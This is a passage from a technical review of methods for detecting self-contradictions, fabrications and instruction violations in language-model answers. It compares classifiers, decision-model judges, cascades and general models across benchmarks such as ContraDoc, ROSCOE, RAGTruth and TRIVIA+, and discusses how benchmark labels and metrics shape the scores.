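As with checklists of requirements, the true share would be lower than in the table if errors overlap. But a 1% false alarm rate across 780 pairs still produces about eight false alarms per answer on average.

### Reducing false alarms

The first remedy is a higher threshold. To flag only 5% of contradiction-free 40-sentence answers, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one consistent pair in 15,000. A developer would need tens of thousands of labelled pairs to confirm a rate that low. With a strict threshold, the classifier also tends to miss contradictions that are worded indirectly, such as "A fee applies" and "There is nothing left for you to pay."

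Another remedy is to compare only sentences on the same subject. If the detector pairs each of the 40 sentences with the three most similar ones, at most 120 pairs remain. With a false-positive rate of 1% per pair, it would still flag 70% of sound answers, so it also needs a stricter threshold. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per pair reduces that share to 11%. This selection can miss contradictory sentences that share few words, such as "Refunds take ten days" and "The money will be in your account tomorrow."

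Resolving pronouns removes a different source of false alarms. "It is free" and "It costs $15" conflict only if "it" means the same thing in both sentences. Before the classifier compares them, a language model can replace the first "it" with "standard delivery" and the second with "express delivery". If the model substitutes the wrong noun, it can create a false contradiction or hide a real one.

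*LegalWiz* (2025) looks for contradictions in legal documents by filtering sentence pairs and then running an entailment classifier on those that remain. A large language model reviews the pairs that the classifier labels as contradictions and those on which its confidence is 0.7 or lower. People then check the likely contradictions. The language model can correct the classifier's false alarms and some of its uncertain misses, but it never receives pairs that the filter removed or that the classifier labeled consistent with confidence above 0.7.

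None of these remedies catches a contradiction among three statements. Checking every group of three among 40 sentences would take 9,880 comparisons. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) instead trains a network to score a whole set of statements at once, using examples of compatible and incompatible sets. This avoids the separate comparisons, but the training and test data are adapted from collections of short statements rather than long answers.

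### Contradictions between reasoning steps

To test ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues had five expert annotators mark errors in 965 step-by-step solutions, most of them written by GPT-3. In one of their examples of a contradiction, a model wrote that all the graphite was inside a nuclear reactor and, in the next sentence, that some of it was outside. The table compares the pairwise self-consistency score with the annotators' marks for logic errors. Golovneva and colleagues reported Somers' D, a rank correlation, which converts to AUROC as (D + 1)/2.

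| Dataset | Solutions with the error | Somers' D | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57 of 200 | 0.219 | 0.61 |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 48 of 195 | 0.192 | 0.60 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 20 of 210 | 0.187 | 0.59 |
| e-SNLI (explaining entailment verdicts) | 17 of 151 | 0.531 | 0.77 |

The score did well only on e-SNLI, whose subject matter is closest to the classifier's training data. The DROP result was not statistically significant. Part of the weakness comes from the labels, because annotators also marked conclusions that lacked enough support, which may not contradict anything.

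A current general model does better on arithmetic but not on every task. In their study of decision models, Liu and colleagues gave 755 of these solutions to GPT-6 Sol and asked for a verdict without an explanation. Its balanced accuracy was 84% on GSM8K, 61% on DROP, 53% on CosmosQA and 48% on e-SNLI, where guessing would give 50%. Overall, it missed 63% of the 89 solutions labelled as contradictory. That label also covers incoherent reasoning, and 89 solutions across four datasets are too few for precise comparisons. Still, the result is too poor to assume that a strong model can reliably check reasoning steps with a plain yes-or-no prompt.

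### Giving a judge the whole text

A judge that has the whole answer can recognize a correction, work out what "it" refers to and combine three statements. It also gives one verdict instead of one for each of 780 pairs, so its false alarms don't add up across pairs.

The main test of this approach is in *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023). They took news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts of 100 to 2,200 tokens and had GPT-4 write statements that contradicted something in each. Software then either inserted the new statement or replaced the original sentence with it, keeping only versions that still read fluently. Two annotators saw the original statement and its contradiction highlighted and checked that the document contradicted itself. The collection has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 consistent ones.

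GPT-4's results depended heavily on the question:

| Task | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | Caught 8% of contradictory documents |
| Say whether it does, and quote the evidence | Caught 39%, and quoted the right sentence in 93% of those |
| List the five most suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | Included the right sentence in 70% of documents (16% by chance) |
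| Find the sentence that conflicts with a given one | Succeeded in 77% |

GPT-4 reported contradictions much more often when asked for quotes, while it wrongly flagged only about 5% of consistent documents. The last row suggests that comparing two statements was easier for GPT-4 than finding them.

People also found the task difficult. In a sample of 150 documents, each read by one person, the readers caught 36% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. GPT-4 caught 40% and wrongly flagged 9%. The readers may have lost track of details in longer texts, so a quick human read-through is a poor way to label documents for contradictions.

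In ContraDoc's five-sentence task, GPT-4 found contradictions about as often in long documents as in short ones, and more often when the conflicting statements were far apart. It found 64% of contradictions in the shortest documents and 68% in the longest. It found 89% when the statements were more than four sentences apart, 63% when they were closer, and 51% when both were in the same sentence. Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of contradiction explains these results better than distance does. GPT-4 found 88% of conflicting numbers and 85% of negations, but only 50% of conflicting emotions, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy "happily". Emotional contradictions were most common in stories.

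These documents are also short by current standards. A 2,200-token text is only a few pages long, so the results don't show that a judge can find two conflicting clauses in a 100-page contract.

### Current models on documents

Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol on all 891 ContraDoc documents. It missed 31% of the contradictory ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones, while Perplexity's decision model missed 45%. The share that GPT-6 Sol caught varied widely:

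| Contradiction | Documents | Caught by GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted alongside the original statement | 178 | 93% |
| Put in place of the original statement | 271 | 53% |
| Negation or number | 63 | 90% |
| Content or fact | 306 | 71% |
| Opinion or emotion | 58 | 40% |

Inserting a contradictory sentence leaves the statement it contradicts in the document. If the new sentence replaces that statement instead, the remaining evidence may be indirect, such as a later event that no longer makes sense. "A fee applies" followed by "You owe nothing" is like an inserted contradiction, so a strong judge should usually catch it. The 53% figure is a better guide for answers in which the conflict is only implied.

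A judge's verdict also has to come with useful evidence. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, point out that a method could find every planted sentence by quoting the entire document. They therefore also measure what share of the quoted sentences are really part of a contradiction. Their method, called redact-and-retry, works as follows:

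1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and which sentences show it.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat until the model finds no more contradictions.
4. Give the model all the sentences it quoted and have it keep only those that are really inconsistent, with a minimum of one.

With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this improved the evidence but not the yes-or-no verdicts, for which no prompting method was clearly best. The final step has to return at least one sentence, so it can't correct a false alarm. Deleting a sentence may also hide a second contradiction involving it. The documents averaged only 37.5 sentences, and Tan and colleagues left the effect of length to future work.

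Long rule books need a stricter standard of evidence, because one section often limits another. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for documents that specify how an AI model should behave. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, must describe a specific situation in which two rules apply and no behaviour could satisfy both. It must also explain why no exception or priority rule in the document resolves the conflict. In the shop's case, this would prevent a false alarm about "Cancelling is free" if another section limits that rule to the first 30 days.

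A model that can find contradictions when asked may still miss them during another task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models inconsistent premises in a reasoning task. Five instruction-tuned models never detected the inconsistency, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, almost never did. They seem to have simply completed the chain of reasoning. Models trained to reason did better but remained unreliable. A separate check for contradictions is therefore useful even when a reasoning model writes the answer.

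### Contradictions between turns of a conversation

To detect self-contradiction in a conversation, a detector needs to know what the assistant said earlier. *VISTA* (2025) tested this on dialogues in which a model's turn contradicts one of its previous turns. Its basic method splits each turn into claims and verifies them without the full dialogue, and with one model its F1 was only 1.6%. Adding the dialogue history to the prompt raised F1 by 61.2 points in one case, mainly because the model caught contradictions it had missed before. With the history, the method beat an ordinary judge prompt for four of the five models tested. Most of the weaker models also did much worse without a list of claims extracted from earlier turns.

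The number of claim pairs to compare grows quickly. An assistant that makes three claims in each of 20 turns has made 60 claims, which form 1,770 pairs. A detector that runs after every turn only has to compare the new claims with the earlier ones, but by the end of the conversation it has made nearly all of those comparisons, and each one could have raised a false alarm.

A detector also has to allow for facts that the user changes. Suppose a customer reports cancelling on day 45, and the assistant replies that a fee applies. The customer then corrects the date to day 25, and the assistant replies that there is no fee. Both replies were right given what the customer had said, but a detector that compares only the assistant's turns would flag them. If the assistant had reversed its answer without new information from the customer, that would be a self-contradiction. *SKG-Eval* (2026) keeps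 a record of the facts in the conversation and treats a change that the user authorized as an update. Its diagnostic test has only six specially written conversations, so it is still unclear how well this works in ordinary customer support.

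## The same detectors compared across error types

Scores for fabrication and self-contradiction usually come from different studies that use different detectors, answers and measures. In their study of decision models, Liu and colleagues instead tested the same six judges on every type of error. Five are decision models: Jev, d1, Perplexity's Decider, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions (Luna) and Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose language model.

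The test used 9,852 items from six existing datasets whose labels already name the type of error.

| Error type | Datasets | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated fact | FAVABench, HADTest | 344 | 1,277 |
| Fabrication | FAVABench, HADTest | 339 | 1,277 |
| Unfaithful to the source | RAGTruth | 943 | 1,732 |
| Self-contradiction | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 538 | 1,108 |
| Instruction violation | IF-RewardBench, English part | 1,600 | 694 |

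FAVABench contains answers by ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors. In HADTest, from *HAD* by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o inserted one error into each faulty answer, and two annotators checked the result. Some answers count under both of the first two types, so the 9,852 items come from 8,460 distinct records.

Each judge received the answer, an instruction and a definition of the error. Only the faithfulness task included a source, so judges could check for misstated facts and fabrications only against what they had learned in training. "Fabrication" is slightly broader here than elsewhere because it includes overclaims, such as a disputed opinion presented as settled fact.

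### Accuracy by error type

The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Misstated fact | Fabrication | Unfaithful | Self-contradiction | Instruction violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.0 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| d1 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| Clef | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 64.5 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78.9 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
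| Luna | 77.8 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.6 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 77.1 | 78.9 |

The best decision model roughly equals GPT-6 Sol on fabrication and faithfulness, but trails it by about 3 points on misstated facts, 4 on self-contradiction and 8 on instruction violations. The Perplexity Decider is the best decision model on every type except fabrication, where Luna is best. But Luna is the worst of the six on faithfulness and instruction violations.

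The decision models were much cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol cost $30.80 for the whole benchmark and took 2.1 seconds per verdict on average. The decision models cost between $0.21 (Perplexity) and $2.59 (Clef) and took between 0.26 and 0.51 seconds.

### Equal scores with opposite errors

On faithfulness, the Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. On the benchmark's 2,675 answers, the Decider misses about 297 faulty answers and wrongly flags 55 good ones, while GPT-6 Sol misses about 56 and wrongly flags 499. When the Decider flags an answer, it is right 92% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-6 Sol.

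A shop that blocks flagged replies automatically might prefer the Decider, because it would rarely block a good answer. GPT-6 Sol might suit a shop that has staff review every flag and would have to honour any invented refund.

The pattern of detector errors also varies across datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of faulty answers missed and the second is the percentage of sound answers wrongly flagged.

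| Error type and dataset | Jev | Perplexity Decider | Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated fact, FAVABench | 38 / 29 | 28 / 42 | 5 / 63 | 17 / 48 |
| Misstated fact, HADTest | 42 / 8 | 41 / 6 | 27 / 27 | 28 / 12 |
| Fabrication, FAVABench | 25 / 34 | 56 / 16 | 15 / 48 | 41 / 22 |
| Fabrication, HADTest | 5 / 20 | 8 / 3 | 9 / 19 | 8 / 7 |
| Unfaithful, RAGTruth | 21 / 14 | 31 / 3 | 2 / 70 | 6 / 29 |
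| Self-contradiction, ContraDoc | 49 / 14 | 45 / 5 | 56 / 8 | 31 / 13 |
| Self-contradiction, ROSCOE | 81 / 4 | 58 / 7 | 70 / 8 | 63 / 7 |
| Instruction violation, IF-RewardBench | 20 / 56 | 41 / 17 | 3 / 89 | 14 / 28 |

Jev misses most self-contradictions in ROSCOE's reasoning chains but flags more than half of the answers that follow their instructions. Luna flags nearly every output in the faithfulness and instruction-following tests. A higher threshold or a different prompt might correct some of these errors, but Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each error type and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

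### Errors made with high confidence

All six judges were overconfident on average. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for Jev, d1, Clef and the Perplexity Decider, by 16 points for GPT-6 Sol, and by 18 points for Luna. The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is loose because it writes an estimate of its own confidence, whereas a decision model directly returns a probability for each verdict.

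GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, and 69% of its errors were among them. Clef made few errors at that level of confidence, mainly because it gave only 25% of its verdicts a score that high. If a team sent every verdict below 0.9 to a person, that person would review 12% of GPT-6 Sol's verdicts and see 31% of its errors, or review 75% of Clef's verdicts and see 90% of its errors.

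Luna was confident in 65% of its verdicts, and 77% of those were correct. On faithfulness, fewer than half of its verdicts were correct at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, so its confidence there was a misleading guide to which verdicts to accept.

Some confident "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. When a member of Li and colleagues' team checked disputed verdicts on 240 HaluEval answers, only 10 of Jev's 30 apparent errors and 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 32 still counted as errors. HaluEval is not one of the six datasets here, so their share of wrong labels may be quite different.

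A cascade needs confidence to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The decision models averaged 0.75 on fabrication, 0.74 on faithfulness, 0.70 on both misstated facts and self-contradiction, and 0.64 on instruction violations. Confidence is least informative on instruction violations, where the decision models also trail GPT-6 Sol the most.

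Overconfidence also depended more on the dataset than on the model. Among the decision models, differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation, and differences between models explained 15%. A model's calibration on one kind of answer therefore does little to predict its calibration on another.

### Combining decision models

Decision models use so few resources that a developer can run several. Liu and colleagues took the three most accurate decision models for each error type and combined them in three ways.

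In majority voting, all three judge models evaluate every answer, and the verdict with at least two votes wins. In arbitration, two judges evaluate each answer, and the third votes only if they disagree. Arbitration produces the same verdicts at roughly half the cost, because a third vote can't change the result when two judges already agree.

The cascade depends on confidence:

1. The strongest of the three models judges every answer.
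2. It keeps its most confident verdicts and passes the rest, for example the least confident 20%, to the second model.
3. The second model does the same and passes its least confident verdicts to the third.
4. The third model decides whatever reaches it.

Suppose the shop's answer with an invented $15 fee goes to the Perplexity Decider, Jev and d1. The Decider labels it "faulty" with a confidence of 0.95, while the other two label it "sound" at 0.60 and 0.55. Majority voting passes the answer because the two weaker, uncertain models outnumber the stronger, confident one. The cascade uses the Decider's label and never runs the others. If the Decider's confidence had been 0.55, the cascade would have sent the answer to Jev.

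Voting scored about one point higher than the best single model on misstated facts and fabrication, but lower on the other three error types. The cascade was more accurate than voting on all five.

Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of deferral rates for each error type, from 0% to 50% at each of the two stages. Picking the best combination using the same answers it is scored on makes the result look better than it is, so they also chose the rates and matching confidence thresholds on four-fifths of the answers and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The cascade column gives the balanced accuracy from this held-out test.

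| Error type | Order of models | Best single model | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated fact | Perplexity, Luna, Jev | 78.9% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Fabrication | Luna, Jev, Perplexity | 82.7% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Unfaithful | Perplexity, Jev | 82.7% | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Self-contradiction | Perplexity alone | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Instruction violation | Perplexity, Clef, d1 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 78.9% |

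The cascades cost between 0.6% and 3.3% as much as GPT-6 Sol. On the first three types, their gain over the best single model is statistically significant, but their lead over GPT-6 Sol is not, so it is safer to say the cascades match it. Even the fairer test has a weakness, because Liu and colleagues chose and ordered the models using all the answers, including those they tested on.

On faithfulness, the best cascade never used its third model. The Decider rarely gives false alarms but misses many faulty answers. Jev misses fewer, probably by catching some of the errors on which the Decider had low confidence, while adding a few more false alarms.

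### Why cascades fail on self-contradiction and instructions

On self-contradiction, every deferral rate above zero made the result worse. A second model can help only if it is right where the first one is wrong, and here the models' errors overlap heavily. Overlap is the number of answers both models judge wrongly, divided by the number at least one judges wrongly. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.57 between the Perplexity Decider and each of the other decision models. The second model therefore has few errors it can correct, and it can overturn correct verdicts.

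Another problem with instruction violations is that confidence hardly separates right verdicts from wrong ones. As a result, the Decider poorly picks out the answers it got wrong when it passes answers on.

Adding GPT-6 Sol as the last stage of the cascade might help more than adding another decision model, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. On faithfulness, the Decider is wrong on about 13% of answers and GPT-6 Sol on about 21%, but both are wrong on only 4%, so always trusting the right one would give 96% accuracy. No confidence score is that good, but there is room for improvement. On self-contradiction and instruction violations, there is less to gain because both are wrong on 11–13% of answers.

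Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar limit when decision models and cheaper language models graded answers against rubrics. Shared errors seem to be the main obstacle to cascades, whether or not the second judge writes text.

### Does the error type explain the differences?

Each error type has its own datasets, which differ in answer length, in the models that wrote the answers, and in how the errors arose. The scores therefore don't establish that decision models are good at checking facts and bad at checking logic and instructions.

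HADTest and FAVABench both contain misstated facts and fabrications, which allows a partial test of whether one is easier to detect than the other. On HADTest, all six judges were 12 to 18 points more accurate on fabrications than on misstated facts. On FAVABench, the judges ranged from 5 points less accurate on fabrications to 4 points more accurate. If fabrications were simply easier to detect, the advantage should appear in both datasets.

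Pooling the datasets causes a separate distortion. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on misstated facts was 67.3% on FAVABench and 80.4% on HADTest, but 81.6% when Liu and colleagues pooled the two. The pooled figure is higher than either because each kind of answer comes mostly from the dataset where GPT-6 Sol judges that kind better. About two-thirds of the faulty answers come from FAVABench, where it flags a lot and so catches more of them, and nearly nine-tenths of the sound answers come from HADTest, where it flags little and so passes more of them.

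The same thing happens with self-contradiction. GPT-6 Sol leads the Perplexity Decider by 3.9 points on the pooled data but by only 2.7 points on ContraDoc, and it trails by 2.0 points on ROSCOE. The ROSCOE difference could be due to chance, since the dataset has only 89 faulty reasoning chains. Still, a decision model's disadvantage on self-contradiction looks smaller and less certain than it does in the pooled data.

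Faithfulness and instruction violations have one dataset each, but the results vary widely within them. This table again gives balanced accuracy.

| Answers | Number | Jev | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfaithful to the source** | | | | |
| Replies to questions | 875 | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Summaries | 900 | 74% | 72% | 82% |
| Text written from structured data | 900 | 82% | 86% | 79% |
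| Written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 891 | 66% | 54% | 80% |
| Written by Llama-2 models | 1,348 | 82% | 85% | 78% |
| Written by Mistral-7B | 436 | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| **Instruction violation** | | | | |
| Single request | 984 | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Longer conversation | 574 | 53% | 63% | 72% |
| With a system prompt | 736 | 59% | 68% | 85% |

The Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol tied on faithfulness on average, but this average hides large differences in both directions. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the Decider was barely better than chance and GPT-6 Sol led it by 26 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably made fewer errors than the other models, so this lead may depend on a small number of faulty answers. But they were also the most capable models in the collection, and a company today would be checking answers from even more capable models. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the Decider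 could replace GPT-6 Sol for checking those answers.

The gap on instructions was also uneven, at 2 points for single requests and 17 points for answers governed by a system prompt. The shop's chatbot has a system prompt, so the 8-point average would understate the gap for its answers.

Both detectors also caught a larger share of the answers that contained more errors. The Decider caught 57% of unfaithful answers with one marked error, such as an otherwise correct reply that invents a $15 fee, and 96% of those with three or more. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% and 99%. Among answers that violated instructions, the Decider caught 46% of those that broke one requirement and 74% of those that broke at least three, compared with 76% and 98% for GPT-6 Sol.

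The Decider caught 91% of contradictions when the contradictory sentence appeared alongside the original, but only 32% when it replaced the original and the conflict was indirect. A benchmark with only the first kind might have made detecting self-contradiction look like a strength of decision models.

Li and colleagues' comparison of Jev with GPT-6 Astra also suggests that error type is too coarse a category to explain the differences between judges. The two were equally accurate on ordinary LLMBar pairs, but Jev trailed by 18.2 points on pairs in which the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction, even though both sets test instruction following.

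They also sorted items from three benchmarks by how many of 13 other judges got each one wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 judged correctly, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 Astra 99.7%. On the 311 that at least 10 got wrong, both scored 9.6%, although many of those labels are doubtful. The two models differed mainly on the items in between, by as much as 15.3 points where six to nine of the other judges were wrong. A dataset with many moderately difficult items will therefore show a large gap between a decision model and a strong general model, whatever type of error it contains.

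### How much did GPT-6 Sol reason?

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. They don't report how much the model was set to reason, which matters because OpenAI's interface lets developers choose this, and some models have a "none" option.

Based on the costs, GPT-6 Sol produced roughly 100 output tokens per verdict, including the label and the two probabilities. Luna cost $1.04 at $0.10 per million input tokens, so it processed about 10.4 million tokens. If GPT-6 Sol processed the same amount at $2 per million, its input cost about $20.80. The remaining $10 of its $30.80 total would pay for about a million output tokens at $10 per million.

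GPT-6 Sol therefore had room for at most a few short sentences of reasoning, and may have done none. A judge can't carefully compare the statements in a 2,000-token document in that space. The study compares decision models with a general model that answers almost immediately, and doesn't measure what reasoning adds.

Longer reasoning might well raise GPT-6 Sol's scores, particularly on ROSCOE, where its balanced accuracy was close to chance on two of the four sources. It might also change little, since Rao and Callison-Burch's main conclusions stayed the same when they reran their language-model judges at high reasoning effort. But those judges graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, which takes less reasoning than finding a contradiction between two reasoning steps.

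### Small classifiers and reasoning judges on typed errors

The study also includes no entailment or fact-checking classifier. Other researchers have compared small classifiers with judges, but mostly on the single question of whether a source supports an answer. Tamber et al. and Seo et al. included reasoning models among the judges in their comparisons. Faujdar and Kadvani wanted to test methods that run on a laptop, so they included no judge.

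*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) divided unfaithful claims into six types. Language models wrote a summary of a news or encyclopedia article, checked it against the article and then introduced one error of a chosen type. People verified the 519 test examples. Each detector had to determine whether there was an error and, if so, identify its type. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the prompt contained no worked example.

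| Type of claim | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | o3 | GPT-5 | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 80.0 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 95.3 |
| Wrong person or thing | 76.2 | 76.2 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 90.5 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 44.8 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 79.3 |
| Wrong reference, such as a pronoun | 50.0 | 9.4 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 95.3 |
| Reversed cause or order of events | 3.3 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 86.7 |
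| Added information | 84.2 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| No error | 84.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 89.3 |

The two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, did no better overall than the other general models. GPT-5 reported an error in 59% of the sound claims. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because no model was tested both with and without it.

Some low scores in the middle of the table may come from judges that noticed an error but misclassified it, which counts as a failure here. For example, if a source says that a customer cancelled because the shop was late, and a summary says that the shop was late because the customer cancelled, a judge might recognize the mistake but call it a wrong relation. Small samples also make the scores less reliable. Judging from the percentages, there are between 21 and 85 faulty claims of each type, so one verdict can move a score by almost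 five points.

The fine-tuned model had a large advantage because it was trained on 15,660 examples made by the same procedure as the test. Most of its lead disappeared on FRANK, an older set of summaries with human error labels. The errors there came from a different source, and Bai and colleagues scored only whether a detector found an error, whatever its type. A fine-tuned Qwen model reached a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5, 75.5% for o3 and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

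All six error types in *InFi-Check* concern how a claim relates to a source. It doesn't cover instruction violations or contradictions within an answer, and its main table doesn't include an entailment classifier.

Vectara's *why does deepseek r1 hallucinate so much* compared a small classifier with reasoning judges by measuring how often each agreed with human labels on summaries by two DeepSeek models. Summaries by R1, a reasoning model, contained more "benign" (unsupported but sensible) additions than the other model's.

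| Detector | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM, a small classifier | 88% | 70% |
| Judge | 14% | 63% |
| Judge with reasoning | 17% | 67% |
| Judge with reasoning, one sentence at a time | 78% | 62% |

The R1 column needs care, partly because HHEM is Vectara's own product. One judge also agrees with people on only 14% of yes-or-no labels, far below chance, most likely because people marked most of these summaries as hallucinated while the judge passed nearly all of them. If so, a detector that flagged every summary would also agree with people most of the time. The V3 column has no such extreme values, and there the classifier was three points ahead of the reasoning judge. Having the judge check one sentence at a time made more difference here than having it reason. It raised the reasoning judge's agreement on R1's summaries from 17% to 78%,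 but lowered it slightly on V3's.

No published study has run an entailment classifier, a fact-checking classifier, a decision model and a reasoning judge on the same set of answers labeled for fabrication, self-contradiction and instruction violations. No published study has compared the same judge with reasoning on and off across those three error types, either. Claims about which kind of detector suits which error therefore combine results from separate tests with arguments about what each detector can take as input.

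HADTest would be a reasonable place to start because the same model inserted all of its errors, so researchers could vary the type of error without changing how the errors were made. Liu and colleagues used only the four of its eleven categories that match misstated facts and fabrications. Because the errors are artificial, researchers would still need to confirm a detector's ranking on mistakes that models made in ordinary use.

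## Where benchmark examples and labels come from

Every benchmark needs faulty answers and a way to decide which answers are faulty. HADTest uses artificial errors, while RAGTruth uses errors from ordinary model answers. The choice of errors and labeling method can change a detector's score as much as switching to another detector.

Belikova and Rykov express this as a formula. A detector d returns an output for each item in a benchmark B, and the evaluator converts that output to the benchmark's format, for instance by applying a threshold. If v is the converted verdict, ℓ the benchmark's label and μ the measure that compares them, then

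score(d, B) = average of μ(v, ℓ) over the items in B

Only d belongs to the detector. The items, the labels and the measure all come from the benchmark, so changing any of them can change the score of the same detector. They classify benchmarks along three axes:

| Axis | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | How did the errors arise? | Natural: models made them while doing the task. Semi-natural: models made them under conditions chosen to cause errors. Synthetic: the benchmark's makers inserted or requested them. |
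| Typology | Which types do the labels distinguish? | Faulty or not; contradicted or merely unsupported; detailed types such as a wrong name or a wrong relation |
| Granularity | What unit gets a label? | The whole answer, a span of words, a single claim, or several of these |

PsiloQA, a semi-natural benchmark, withholds the text a model needs to answer the question. No one deliberately inserts the errors, but the model makes unsupported guesses more often than it would in ordinary use.

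The categories are sometimes hard to apply. Belikova and Rykov list FAVABench as synthetic, but the test answers that Liu and colleagues used in their study of decision models are ordinary model outputs.

### One marked span, four scores

Suppose the shop's chatbot replies, "You have to pay a $15 fee." One annotator marks "$15" as invented, and another marks "a $15 fee". Both labels are reasonable, but the choice between them affects the score of any detector that marks words.

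| Measure | What it rewards | Detector marks "$15", label is "a $15 fee" | Detector marks "a $15 fee", label is "$15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Character IoU | Characters marked by both, divided by characters marked by either | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Character F1 | Precision and recall over characters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Span Coverage F1 | Marks that lie inside a labelled span | 1 | 0 |

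Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 and compared it with other measures on Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked hallucinations in the same answers. When two people marked different words, one person's marks lay inside the other's 22% of the time. To simulate a detector, the researchers treated one annotator's marks as the prediction and the combined marks of the others as the label. In the 376 cases where the prediction lay inside the label, the average score was 0.032 for exact span F1, 0.503 for character IoU, 0.605 for character F1 and 1.000 for Span Coverage F1.

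The score is perfect because Span Coverage F1 ignores how much of the labelled text a detector finds. Marking a single character in each labelled span also scored 1.000, although it covered only 3.1% of the labelled text on average. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure based on overlap.

### TRIVIA+ and its seven requirements

An organic hallucination is an error that a model made in ordinary use, not one that a benchmark's makers inserted or requested. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, put organic errors first in a list of seven properties that a benchmark should have:

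1. The errors are organic.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The sources are long.
4. The training labels include realistic mistakes, since most teams have to train on imperfect labels.
5. The errors include both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions.
6. Several models wrote the answers.
7. The answers cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they reviewed had all seven properties on their list, so they built TRIVIA+, which has all seven. This is less impressive because they wrote the list themselves.

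The researchers took questions and source texts from five datasets covering Wikipedia, web searches, medical articles and reasoning about paragraphs. A large commercial model from 2024 answered the questions, and the researchers kept the questions where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the dataset's reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations among such answers. Two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, then answered the same questions.

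Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no factual claim about the question). After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. The labelling therefore used several votes:

1. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more did so, and if there was still no clear majority, another two.
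2. The researchers estimated each annotator's reliability with a statistical model and removed the least reliable.
3. In the second round, which covered the remaining two-thirds of the data, three people labelled each item.
4. Each sentence received the majority label, and each answer received the strictest label of any of its sentences.

In one example, the source gives the dates and place of the Battle of Gettysburg, and the answer adds that the battle "resulted in over 50,000 casualties". The source doesn't give a casualty figure, so this sentence is labeled "not mentioned" and the whole answer counts as unfaithful, even though the figure is a common estimate.

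The guidelines also settle some borderline cases. One answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article only mentions "Docter", so the claim is labeled "not mentioned". Another gives a share price for August 8, but the source is dated August 1, so the claim is labeled "contradicted". An answer that repeats a mistake in the source is still labeled "supported".

Agreement was only moderate despite this care, with a kappa of 0.46 on items that had three independent votes. The finished benchmark has 3,224 answers, 35% of them unfaithful. The median source has 2,800 characters, compared with 321 in HaluEval's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000.

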